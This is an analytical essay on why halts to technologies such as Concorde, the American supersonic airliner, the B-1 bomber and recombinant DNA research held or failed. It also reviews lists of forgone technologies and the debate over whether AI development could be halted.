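Authority over something a project cannot do without lets one body keep the project halted for as long as it wants, but does not explain why it would keep wanting to. The American aerospace projects seem to fit the claim that such authority makes a halt hold, since they depended on federal money and stopped when the money did. But the same government also controlled the money for the B-1A and the nuclear rocket, and it later resumed both kinds of work. Soviet leaders controlled every laboratory in their biological weapons program and used that control to keep the program going.

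Decision-making rules also matter, as comparing the American airliner with Concorde shows. Both projects relied on public money, had doubtful economics, produced sonic booms and supported jobs that politicians wanted to protect. Early in Concorde's development, in October 1964, Harold Wilson's new Labour government decided to withdraw Britain from the project and sent its aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, to tell the French, according to the British government's *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019). France cut off diplomatic communication with London, and Britain gave in.

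*A Treaty too Far?* explains that the penalties for withdrawing from the 1962 treaty might have made cancelling more expensive than continuing. The treaty also set no maximum cost and did not provide for a review, according to San José State University. In 1969 the attorney general put the chance of "unacceptable costs" from withdrawal at fifty-fifty. In 1974 Wilson again wanted to cancel, but France wanted to build 19 aircraft instead of 16, and Britain reluctantly agreed to continue, Sakade writes in *The Kyoto Economic Review*.

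A halt is more secure if a deadlock between decision-makers leaves the work stopped. In May 1971 the House wanted to revive the American supersonic airliner but the Senate did not, so it stayed cancelled. Work on Concorde continued because Britain and France disagreed about whether to cancel it. Concorde was also closer to completion by 1971, which may have made it harder to stop, but that cannot explain why Britain failed to withdraw in 1964, when neither aircraft had flown.

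Consent can sometimes replace formal control. The DNA moratorium of 1974 and the gain-of-function pause of 2014 both stopped fairly cheap biological experiments until somebody had written safety rules. The biologists of 1974 could only ask for cooperation, whereas the White House of 2014 controlled federal grants. Yet the biologists seem to have achieved the more complete halt. Their letter offered no exemptions, while officials exempted many of the projects stopped in 2014. Scientists had helped set the terms in 1974 and expected a decision within months, but in 2014 they had to wait for the government to write a policy.

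Some of this difference may come from record-keeping, because the NIH kept a list of paused projects and nobody kept one in 1974. The influenza researchers who stopped their own work in 2012 resumed after about a year, and none of the voluntary scientific pauses lasted much longer, so these pauses are weak evidence that consent could sustain a halt for a decade.

### The cost of finishing

According to the cost explanation, a halt holds when finishing costs more than the result seems worth. This fits the nuclear bomber, the ramjet and the American airliner. It does not explain the DNA moratorium, because the experiments were cheap and scientists badly wanted to do them.

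Concorde is also a problem for the claim. It cost more than £1.3 billion, compared with the £150 million to £170 million expected in 1962, and only the two national airlines bought it. (The British government's account gives the original estimate as £70 million, perhaps counting only Britain's share.) Ministers who doubted the aircraft was worth the money still continued the project because they also had to consider the cost of stopping.

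Stopping also cost money in the United States. *Supersonic flight* estimated that settling contracts would add $240 million to the government's spending on the airliner, bringing the total to $1.1 billion. By that estimate, cancelling saved only about half of the $500 million needed to fly the prototypes. The larger saving was the $3 billion to $5 billion that Garwin's panel thought preparing the aircraft for production might cost.

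The cost claim can also become circular, because one can always say afterward that the result was not worth the price if the halt held, and that it was if the halt failed. Carter, for example, cancelled the B-1 bomber when it was expected to cost $100 million per aircraft. In June 1981 the new version was expected to cost about $200 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New design touches, $200 million price tag, and all*. Reagan decided the next month to buy 100. Inflation explains part of the increase, but the bomber had not become cheaper, and political leaders had come to value it more.

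The B-1A and the airliner were both large aircraft that depended on federal money and lost it in the 1970s, partly because of their cost. Both also had a president's support when people tried to revive them. The attempt to revive the airliner came after seven weeks, when much of Boeing's team and equipment was still in place, but it failed. The bomber's supporters succeeded after four years. Surviving capacity alone therefore cannot explain why only the bomber was revived.

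Demand explains more of the difference between the B-1 and the supersonic airliner. The B-1's customer was the government, which wanted bombers after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while the airliner had to appeal to airlines that were already losing interest in supersonic flight. After the halts, Congress also paid to close down the airliner project but kept the B-1A flying, through 1981 according to the Federation of American Scientists.

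Cost also affected how much authority Congress had. *Supersonic flight* suggested that private investors, perhaps an American and Japanese consortium, might save the airliner if they promised hundreds of millions of dollars within a few weeks, but this did not happen. Congress could stop the aircraft by withholding public money because the project's prospects were too poor to attract enough private money.

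### What rivals were doing

According to the rivalry explanation, a halt holds when rivals also stop, fail, or do not matter. This explanation is hard to disprove because people can always decide afterward that a rival did not matter. A fair test has to use what decision-makers believed about their rivals at the time.

In two cases, there is evidence that people in the U.S. government had discounted the foreign rival before the American project was cancelled. When *Aviation Week* falsely reported in December 1958 that a Soviet nuclear bomber was flying, the Pentagon was already prepared to let the Soviet Union fly one first and to endure the propaganda, according to Time's *Armed Forces Slow Bird*. Kennedy cancelled the American aircraft more than two years later. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, describes a government panel that reviewed foreign competition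 to the American airliner in 1969. The panel concluded that the threat that had prompted the American program was not materializing and that Concorde's viability was very much in doubt. Members of Congress had access to this assessment before they voted in 1970 and 1971.

A rival can also be working on a technology without the other side knowing. For years American intelligence agencies worried about a Soviet center they suspected of developing beam weapons. In 1992, Garthoff reports, the center turned out to have been studying a nuclear-powered rocket for a mission to Mars. This work could hardly put pressure on Washington to restart its own nuclear rocket program while American analysts mistook it for weapons research.

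A rival's decision to stop may not be enough to make a country stop too. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program after the United States ended its own. The nuclear test moratorium fits the claim that halts depend on rivals much better, because the United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

Neither the American nor the Soviet nuclear-powered aircraft program could make the shielding light enough, and both countries were acquiring long-range missiles. Supporters in Congress and the Air Force repeatedly saved the American program and could appeal to the public, while Soviet leaders could cancel theirs without telling anyone. If Garthoff's date is right, both programs ended in 1961. Technical problems and missiles therefore explain the halts better than the countries' very different political systems do. But the two cases are not fully independent,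 since each government reacted to what it believed the other was doing.

Missiles were only part of the explanation. The US Navy wanted a nuclear-powered flying boat for long reconnaissance and early-warning patrols, which a ballistic missile could not fly. The flying boat's requirements were less demanding than the bomber's, and Britain was willing to sell three mothballed Princess flying boats for testing, but the Navy did not get the funding or authorization to use them. Shielding and reactor size were problems for this aircraft too, so technical difficulty probably mattered even where missiles were no substitute.

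### Why it is hard to separate the causes

Ten cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed. The five cancelled American aerospace projects in the table were all expensive and all depended on one government for money, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of authority and cost. None of the ten cases was an expensive project with plenty of private funding. The cases are also not independent, because the nuclear aircraft, the ramjet and the rocket shared government sponsors and lost missions to some of the same missiles.

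Another problem is that many of the recorded motives come from interested parties. Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, wrote in March 1969 that the government should not subsidize an airliner that was neither commercially attractive nor acceptable to the public. In an April 1970 letter, after Nixon had decided to continue, DuBridge professed faith that American industry would eventually solve the aircraft's problems. When a congressman pressed him, DuBridge replied, "I am a soldier." A historian who had only the 1970 letter would badly misjudge what the president's advisers had thought of the aircraft.

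Cost estimates can be equally misleading. In 1981, Air Force analysts expected the B-1B to cost $27 billion, but Congress would not accept more than about $20 billion. Officials planned some real savings, such as ordering all 100 aircraft under a multiyear contract. But Bodilly describes how they also helped close the gap by moving spare parts and essential support equipment into separate future purchases, which removed those costs from the official total.

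### What starts a halt and what keeps it in force

Fear or ethical objections often start a halt, while money, substitutes and the loss of skilled teams often keep it in force. The American supersonic airliner is an example. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which grew to about 4,000 members. Shurcliff sent newspapers maps of the areas that would hear regular booms. *The Supersonic Transport* credits environmental objections with bringing the aircraft to national attention, but concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities.

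Opponents did not have to keep campaigning for fifty years to prevent the airliner's revival, because fuel became more expensive, slower jets were adequate, and the industry that might have revived it was shrinking. Aerospace employment fell from more than 1.4 million in 1967 to 900,000 in mid-1971, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*.

The test moratorium had no material support. Fear of fallout helped start it, but the weapons laboratories stayed open. The DNA moratorium had no material support either, but it needed to last only until scientists agreed on precautions.

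The pattern has exceptions. Cost helped stop the nuclear bomber and discouraged its revival. Cost also prompted the B-1A's cancellation, but that halt did not hold. Halts can therefore start for reasons other than fear, and one that starts with a sound economic argument can fail when political priorities change.

Cutting national funding may not be enough to stop a technology if local users still want it and can do the work. Cloud seeding, in which aircraft release substances such as silver iodide to change rainfall, is an example, though it was already in use and so was not halted midstream. By 1974 the United States was spending about $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, on research and development, according to Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*. After people learned that the military had used cloud seeding in the Vietnam War, a public outcry led the government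 to cut its funding, which had fallen to barely $1 million a year by 2000, but small-scale seeding to prevent droughts continued.

### Research on how technologies end

Scholars usually study such endings as discontinuation or technological decline. An early work, *A theory of termination in the policy process* (DeLeon, 1977), covered government programs more generally. It gave six reasons why government organizations and policies last so long and proposed giving agencies incentives to end their own failing programs.

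The American supersonic airliner supports that diagnosis. Kennedy's 1963 proposal had identified three dangers that might justify changing or ending the program: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and intolerable sonic booms. *The Supersonic Transport* argues that all three had arisen by the time Nixon chose to continue. Setting conditions for a halt in advance was not enough, because the FAA ran the program and had little reason to enforce them. When Boeing missed its specifications, the agency issued easier ones.

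More recent research covers whole technologies. Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014), in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, treated ending a technology as a task for those who govern it. A 2026 handbook chapter, *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation*, distinguishes deliberate dismantling from passive decline caused by uncoordinated pressures and internal contradictions. Several of the lasting halts combined the two: officials deliberately stopped the work, and then engineers took other jobs or a substitute improved, without anyone intending to make the halt permanent.

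Zahar Koretsky, who studied cloud seeding at Maastricht, argues that a technology needs material resources, knowledge and a shared idea of what it is for. Some theories predict that a technology will disappear if it loses any one of these. Koretsky doubts it is that simple, because cloud seeding survived a collapse in its public reputation. The nuclear rocket is another reason for doubt, since it lost its mission and most of its staff, but its records survived and the Pentagon later found new uses for the idea.

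This research and the cases agree that endings take work and may not last. In the introduction to *Technologies in Decline*, Koretsky, van Lente, Turnheim and Stegmaier write that technologies neither persist nor disappear automatically. *Killing the coal* claims that technologies mostly end bit by bit and never completely, but this fits unfinished projects less well. Coal power has customers, workers and infrastructure that can keep parts of it going. The nuclear bomber and the American supersonic airliner had no regular users, so their programs could end without leaving a smaller version in service.

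Studies of established technologies may therefore exaggerate how hard it is to halt a project midstream. The evidence on established technologies also has gaps. Newell, Trencher and colleagues (2025) note in *Decline by design* that scholars increasingly study policies for reducing the use of carbon-intensive technologies, but still have a limited understanding of how varied these policies are and how much they could cut emissions.

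## Lists of forgone technologies and how they were compiled

Ten halts are a small sample, and several writers have collected more cases. Most wanted to know whether people could slow or stop AI, so they looked for technologies that someone had good reason to pursue but delayed, restricted or gave up. The longest list has about 160 candidates. Few entries are comparable to the nuclear rocket or the supersonic airliner, because the compilers used looser rules and examined only a handful of cases in detail.

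### What the compilers counted

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists about ten areas in which progress or adoption seemed drastically slower than it could be because of concern about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and the development of recreational drugs. Grace guessed at their economic value and gave figures for very few. One was for vaccines against strep A bacteria. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while about 500,000 people worldwide died of the infection each year. Grace included nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but added that perhaps they just aren't useful.

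AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, set a stricter rule for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers cases in which people might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm that would not fall directly on them. An airline that turned down a supersonic jet to avoid losing money would not qualify. Researchers were to find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then answer a standard set of questions about each. As of October 2023, the project's page still listed those questions as forthcoming.

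The resulting list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three cases that the project investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (here, cooling the Earth by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. It also includes 11 "plausible cases" that the project had not investigated, such as airships, nanotechnology and dietary restrictions. At least eight of the subjects also appear in Grace's essay, so neither list is independent confirmation of the other.

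Matthijs Maas used the broadest criterion, including technologies delayed or abandoned for almost any reason. Maas described the collection as about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. It rates how strong each restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, and Maas called these ratings subjective. Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog groups a sample of the cases by cause. For instance, English inventors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and bureaucratic infighting delayed the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles.

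Charlie Harrison started from protest movements, choosing six cases in which the commercial or political pressures seemed comparable to those behind AI. Harrison spent a few hours on each and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of the outcome. The estimate was 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's exit from nuclear power and 30 to 50 for Europe's informal moratorium on approving genetically modified crops. These are one person's judgments, and Harrison corrected the method after a reader found a mistake in the first version, which subtracted the chance of success without protests from 100 percent and so treated success as certain once people protested. Harrison left out the American supersonic airliner, partly because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than protest.

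These compilers all looked for cases where restraint worked, so their lists cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed. *Restricting dangerous research* (2025) also covers failures, including US export controls on cryptography. The United States classified cryptography as a munition in 1954, making it a crime to export without permission. By the 1990s online commerce needed strong encryption, and opponents of the rules were printing algorithms on T-shirts. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech, and the government dropped most of the export restrictions in 2000.

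The same review claims, without citing a source, that Soviet scientists did recombinant DNA experiments during the 1974 moratorium. If they did, the organizers were wrong to call the pause universally observed.

### How AI Impacts valued nuclear power

To show that someone resisted a temptation, a researcher has to estimate what they gave up. In its nuclear power study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) asked what the United States would save each year if strict and frequently changing safety rules had not made new reactors so expensive. The calculation has three inputs:

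- American electricity generation: about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year.
- The share that could switch to nuclear power without rebuilding much of the rest of the grid: 20 percent.
- The saving when a cheaper reactor replaces a coal plant: $20 per megawatt-hour.

Multiplying them gives $16 billion a year, or about 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity. AI Impacts then added the harm from air pollution and carbon dioxide, valuing each ton of carbon dioxide at $51. The results depend heavily on which fuel the reactors replace:

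| Yearly benefit | Replacing coal | Replacing natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | $16 billion | Close to zero |
| Climate damage avoided | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Early deaths avoided | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The coal column is close to an upper limit. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2022, so the reactors would have had to replace almost every remaining coal plant. Any further reactors would have replaced mostly gas and saved little money.

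The $20 saving is the least certain input. One author whom AI Impacts cites thinks nuclear power could cost as little as $30 per megawatt-hour, against $50 for coal. AI Impacts also worked out a figure of its own, starting from an American cost of $150, of which construction makes up 80 percent. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter as much, so matching it would bring the total down to:

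$150 × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 4) = $60

The financial firm Lazard, the source of the $150 figure, estimates that coal costs roughly $70 to $160. The saving could therefore be $10 to $100 per megawatt-hour, or $8 billion to $80 billion a year. But if American builders only halved their construction costs, nuclear power would cost $90, more than the cheapest coal and more than gas even at the top of Lazard's range.

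Recent experience suggests that American reactors are far from matching South Korean costs. The last two large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened seven years late and cost about $16.5 billion per gigawatt, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. AI Impacts had assumed $7 billion to $12.5 billion for the United States and $2 billion to $3 billion for South Korea. Matching South Korea's costs would mean cutting Vogtle's by roughly 80 percent or more, though the figures may use dollars of different years. AI Impacts' estimate also assumes that regulation explains the whole gap, but experienced crews and repeated designs may account for some of it.

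The German estimate is better grounded because it concerns reactors that actually closed. AI Impacts took it from a study by economists, who found that shutting half of the country's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths. Avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was worth only $0.2 billion. These figures fall within the ranges on AI Impacts' summary list, $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The American study's totals are well above those ranges.

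### Who would have gained

A technology may benefit the world greatly without giving those who could pursue it much incentive to do so. A utility that replaced a coal plant with a reactor could sell the electricity, but it could not charge people for living longer. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The group could not say whether the decision-makers had closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion at stake.

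The estimated benefit of geoengineering depends on whose gains are counted. AI Impacts estimated that it would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year more than it does from its existing climate policies, and an oil company's gain would be marginal.

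Estimates for challenge trials have the same problem, and their inputs are also very uncertain. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study finding that such trials could have sped up the licensing of COVID-19 vaccines by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The higher figure is eight times the lower one, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of months saved. Those years of life mattered enormously to patients, but it is unclear how much Pfizer or Moderna would have earned from selling the same vaccines a little sooner.

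### Five kinds of entry

The lists mix decisions made at very different stages of a technology's life:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Never attempted | Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb; cooling the whole planet with reflective particles |
| Delayed | The flying shuttle, a simple weaving device that nobody introduced until 1733; strep A vaccine trials |
| Stopped midstream | Nuclear-powered aircraft; some recombinant DNA experiments; a US military program to build "machines that think" |
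| Restricted or banned in use | Nuclear power in Germany and Italy; fracking; CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer |
| Abandoned as unworkable or outcompeted | Airships; early electric cars, though people dispute the reason |

None of the three cases AI Impacts investigated is a midstream halt to a whole technology. Nuclear power was already in commercial use. Challenge trials are rare but continue, with about 30 starting each year, or 2 percent of infectious-disease trials, according to PharmaVoice. One challenge trial helped a cholera vaccine win US approval in 2016.

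Geoengineering comes closest, because scientists had planned two outdoor experiments since 2010 and carried out neither. Environmental groups opposed both, but the lead scientist on the British one attributed its cancellation to a conflict of interest over a patent. Other research on geoengineering continued and has since expanded. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, published by Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology, reports that public funding grew significantly in 2025, led by a £57 million British program.

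Newer lists are similarly mixed. *What if we just didn’t build AGI* (2025) offers five "existence proofs for restraint": the treaties on biological weapons, atmospheric nuclear tests and nuclear weapons in space, the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and bans on human cloning. Asilomar is the only one in which people who had paused their own experiments were deciding how to resume them. The test treaty moved explosions underground, and the space treaty banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not building them. The essay concedes that several of these choices were easy because there was little money to lose or another weapon could serve the same purpose.

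Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to advanced AI, use looser examples in "Can a technology really be stopped?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mention drugs, housing construction and pest control, and note that every American state requires a licensing exam for hairdressers. These rules limit who may do the work and how, but they do not make hairdressing a forgone technology.

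Maas's sample contains more midstream halts because many of its entries are government projects, but a single entry can combine halted projects with ones that never began. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states "undertook or considered" and says most were abandoned, but a country that only considered a bomb had no program to stop. Sweden is a better example of a midstream halt, since it had the technical ability to build a bomb by the late 1950s and did not formally give up until 1968. By then, however, its leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone and wanted the money for other purposes.

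Halts to work that the people doing it wanted to continue are even harder to find. The nuclear-powered aircraft qualifies, because the Air Force had spent years rescuing it, and so do the DNA experiments. The program to build machines that think is a more doubtful case, because DARPA itself ended it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions.

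### Disputes over motives

The entries are harder to sort by motive than by stage. In the 1900s, electric cars had about as much of the American market as gasoline cars. Maas attributed the decline of these early electric cars to local culture, as buyers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A reader who commented on the essay found this deeply implausible and thought weak batteries were the real reason, citing a graph in which the energy stored per unit of battery rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020.

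Another reader replied that the two explanations were connected. People thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and did not need hand cranking, and a more fashionable electric car might have attracted money for better batteries. That is possible, but closing the gap would have taken a great deal of investment. The battery graph does not settle the question, since it begins about eighty years after buyers made their choice. At the least, the case is too doubtful to count as an example of a technology that worked well enough but lost because of taste.

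Some of Maas's other explanations are incomplete. The essay includes the nuclear ramjet among weapons the United States gave up because of concerns over risks and treaty commitments. But ballistic missiles had also taken over the ramjet's missions, which would have been a reason to drop it even if it had been safe.

Maas acknowledged that exact motives can be hard to determine and warned that the survey might be too short, because it could include only publicly documented cases. Some governments may have considered a technology and dropped it without leaving an accessible record.

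## Whether the record of forgone technologies shows that AI could be halted

Most people who collect forgone technologies do so to answer a common claim, that nobody can stop AI because nobody has ever stopped a valuable technology. They argue from precedent: people have done it before, so they could do it again. Garrison Lovely made this argument in The Guardian in 2025, citing recombinant DNA and human cloning as evidence that no technology is inevitable. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

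1. People have given up or long delayed valuable technologies.
2. Concern about harm was one of the causes, not only a lack of promise.
3. AI does not differ from those technologies in a way that breaks the pattern.
4. Halting AI is therefore feasible.

Its supporters differ in how much they claim. Grace writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and that economic forces are weaker than people think, but asks only that slowing AI get serious thought. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts writes that, after 1978, the United States did not start and finish another nuclear power plant until 2023. Someone told this in 1978 might have expected a war or an economic collapse, but Heninger says that regulation held back one industry while the rest of society carried on, and thinks the same could happen to AI. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, is more cautious and says that the history offers no blueprint.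 Yudkowsky and Soares are the most confident. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity "absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress" and that the real obstacle is public ignorance of the danger.

### The case that technology is inevitable

The strongest opponents of the argument deny that people can give up a truly valuable technology for good. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley: barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, so they have an interest in the conclusion. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Peter Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.)

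The essay offers two kinds of evidence. Inventors often reach the same result independently once the groundwork exists. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered the modern way to smelt aluminum. Isolated societies also develop similar things. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies before they met. The essay extends the pattern to AI, estimating that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

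A study by the writer Brian Potter gives this view some support. Potter had Anthropic's Claude model estimate when each of a wide range of inventions first became possible. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) concludes from the results that most useful technologies arrive soon after they become possible. Potter's figures, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, show that "soon" overstates the speed, since 107 of 166 inventions appeared within 50 years of their earliest plausible date and 59 took longer. A 50-year delay is short in the history of technology, but a pause of that length would be very long for AI.

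A valuable technology can also go undeveloped for years without anyone opposing it. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop it as a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. The delay is evidence against a strong economic pull toward every useful invention, but it doesn't show that anyone chose to hold back.

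In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize point by point. Drago grants that societies often converge on the same technologies but notes exceptions, such as the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Drago's main complaint is that Mechanize's essay starts with a claim about technologies in general and ends with one about only those that offer quick, overwhelming advantages. Mechanize sets aside nuclear power because coal and gas are adequate substitutes, and human cloning because it would take decades to benefit any country and has been feasible for only about one generation. Drago objects that if Mechanize reclassifies every abandoned technology as unimportant, no evidence could count against the theory.

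Whether countries will forgo a technology that has no substitute can be tested, provided the test is chosen in advance. Mechanize proposes nuclear weapons as the test, and the result is mixed. Several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it, but Heninger notes that only about ten countries have them, far fewer than could build them. Kazakhstan inherited a large arsenal from the Soviet Union and gave it up by 1995 with American money and technical help, according to *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023). Individual governments can therefore refuse even a decisive weapon, but their refusals have not rid the world of it. A halt to AI would have to be more complete than that to satisfy people who fear that a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

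### What happened to human cloning

So many people called human cloning inevitable that it is a useful check on such claims. Karpf reread *Wired* magazine's coverage from the years after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote there that cloning was inevitable because someone else would do it if he did not. A February 2001 cover story predicted a human clone within 12 months, but more than two decades later there was still none.

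Karpf's explanation is that research depends on laboratories, money and colleagues rather than on lone geniuses who break the rules. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A university team that secretly tried to clone a person would have had to deceive its ethics board, and the researchers would all have risked their careers on an experiment that would probably fail. Karpf also argues that calling a technology inevitable changes the question from whether to build it to when, so its supporters don't have to defend it.

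The failed predictions refute the slogan that whatever can be done will be done, but they are weaker evidence that AI could be halted. Karpf thinks the case for cloning people was never compelling, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, says the bans seem to have succeeded simply because very few people wanted the technology. Karpf also stresses that private investors avoid research with very uncertain results, but they are paying for frontier AI.

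### A more careful version of inevitability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", as Sandberg quotes it, is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities that technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with a delay of two centuries. It also cannot show that an attempt to halt AI permanently and worldwide must fail, because such an attempt would aim to make its condition, continued development, false in one field.

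Competition is a better reason to expect a halt to fail. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, added it to the case in 1993. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build it first. Fisher and Severini observe that believing in such a future itself creates pressure to get there first. The prediction may therefore help cause the race it describes, and that race could weaken if leaders' beliefs changed.

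### Whether fear of harm stopped anything

People may have given up valuable technologies only when those technologies disappointed them. The nuclear bomber was too heavy, the American supersonic airliner would probably have lost money, and ballistic missiles took over the nuclear ramjet's job. If so, we can learn little from the record about halting a technology that works and sells.

Maas replies that hindsight makes abandoned technologies look less workable than they seemed at the time. Maas adds that governments have shown more restraint than their apparent interests would predict, and more than many contemporaries expected. This is a good reason to reexamine cases that look like simple failures, but we can't know in advance what we will find. In the American aerospace cancellations, worries about harm coincided with high costs or a substitute, and nobody can say how much the worries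 would have achieved alone.

Some cases are clearer. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 thought the work was very promising. In 2021 a Harvard-led team planned a geoengineering test flight in Sweden that would not have released any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an Indigenous organization, objected in an open letter, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, estimates that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. This is another rough judgment, but the timing suggests that protest mattered.

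Concern about harm can therefore stop promising work, but it remains doubtful whether such concern can stop people with a great deal of money at stake. The geoengineers and most of the biologists worked at universities or research institutes, and Harrison warns that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than large companies that have already invested heavily in AI.

Grace replies that if people readily give up technologies that would hurt them, and advanced AI would probably kill its makers, then AI is a poor bet too. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. But this argument works only if the people in charge believe the danger is real. Grace acknowledges that they might be mistaken about it, or might expect to gain before the harm arrives. The dispute then depends on evidence about AI itself,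 which the history of other technologies cannot provide.

### How AI differs from the precedents

Maas concedes that AI lacks, or has only weakly, several features that seem to have helped past restraint:

- a long period of development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way
- a single institution in firm control of the technology
- public aversion

A single government funded the nuclear-powered bomber for fifteen years, and the project produced nothing to sell. The contrast with AI is sharper now than when Maas was writing in August 2022, because hundreds of millions of people have since started using AI products. Maas also says that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated bans on weapons possible.

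Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, makes a broader objection in the book *The Coming Wave*. As Harrison summarizes it, AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or printing, and such technologies always spread in the end. Japan kept out much foreign technology for almost 300 years, and the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, but both eventually gave way. (Sandberg cautions that there is little evidence of a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing.)

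Harrison replies that even if every such technology eventually spreads, a society may be able to hold one back for a long time, as Suleyman's own examples suggest. Harrison also doubts that general-purpose technologies are the right comparison, because individual tinkerers developed many of them, whereas a handful of very large companies build frontier AI. A government can find a few large companies much more easily than thousands of tinkerers, but the companies can also afford to lobby against a halt.

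Sandberg's chapter offers a more useful comparison because it covers failed bans as well as successful ones. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. The incentives to develop AI are strong and many parties are involved, but training the most advanced models still takes infrastructure that is hard to hide.

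That advantage largely disappears once a model exists. According to *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Heninger writes that regulators can prevent a technology from being invented much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. If so, the precedents are most relevant to AI models that nobody has trained yet.

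Heninger also argues that officials cannot easily tell the economic promise of advanced AI from the hype around other technologies, so they may not feel compelled to pursue it. The argument was more persuasive in 2023, before officials could see what current models do.

None of these differences makes a halt impossible, but together they rule out simply applying the success rate of past halts to AI, even if someone knew that rate.

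### The missing denominator

Nobody does know it. Suppose that all of the roughly 160 candidates on Maas's list turned out to be real. The share of technologies that people gave up would depend on how many serious candidates there had been:

160 ÷ 400 = 40 percent

160 ÷ 40,000 = 0.4 percent

The list doesn't show how often technologies are given up, because it doesn't include the total number of serious candidates. It is equally consistent with a rate of 40 percent, which would make giving up a technology ordinary, and 0.4 percent, which would make it a rare exception. None of the other lists gives the total either. It would be hard to define, since someone would have to decide whether every patent, weapon sketch and research proposal counts as a serious candidate.

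The right denominator also depends on whether the question is how often technologies are halted or how often attempts to halt them succeed. Most technologies never face a serious attempt to stop them, so their spread is little evidence about whether such attempts work. Suppose opponents seriously tried to stop 320 of 40,000 candidates, and the 160 successes were all among those 320. The overall rate would still be 0.4 percent, but half of the attempts would have succeeded. Someone considering a campaign to halt AI would care more about the success rate of attempts.

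Selection bias affects the evidence on both sides. AI Impacts and most of the other compilers searched for cases of restraint, a method that can find many successes without showing how many attempts at restraint failed. Some entries may also count as forgone only because too little time has passed.

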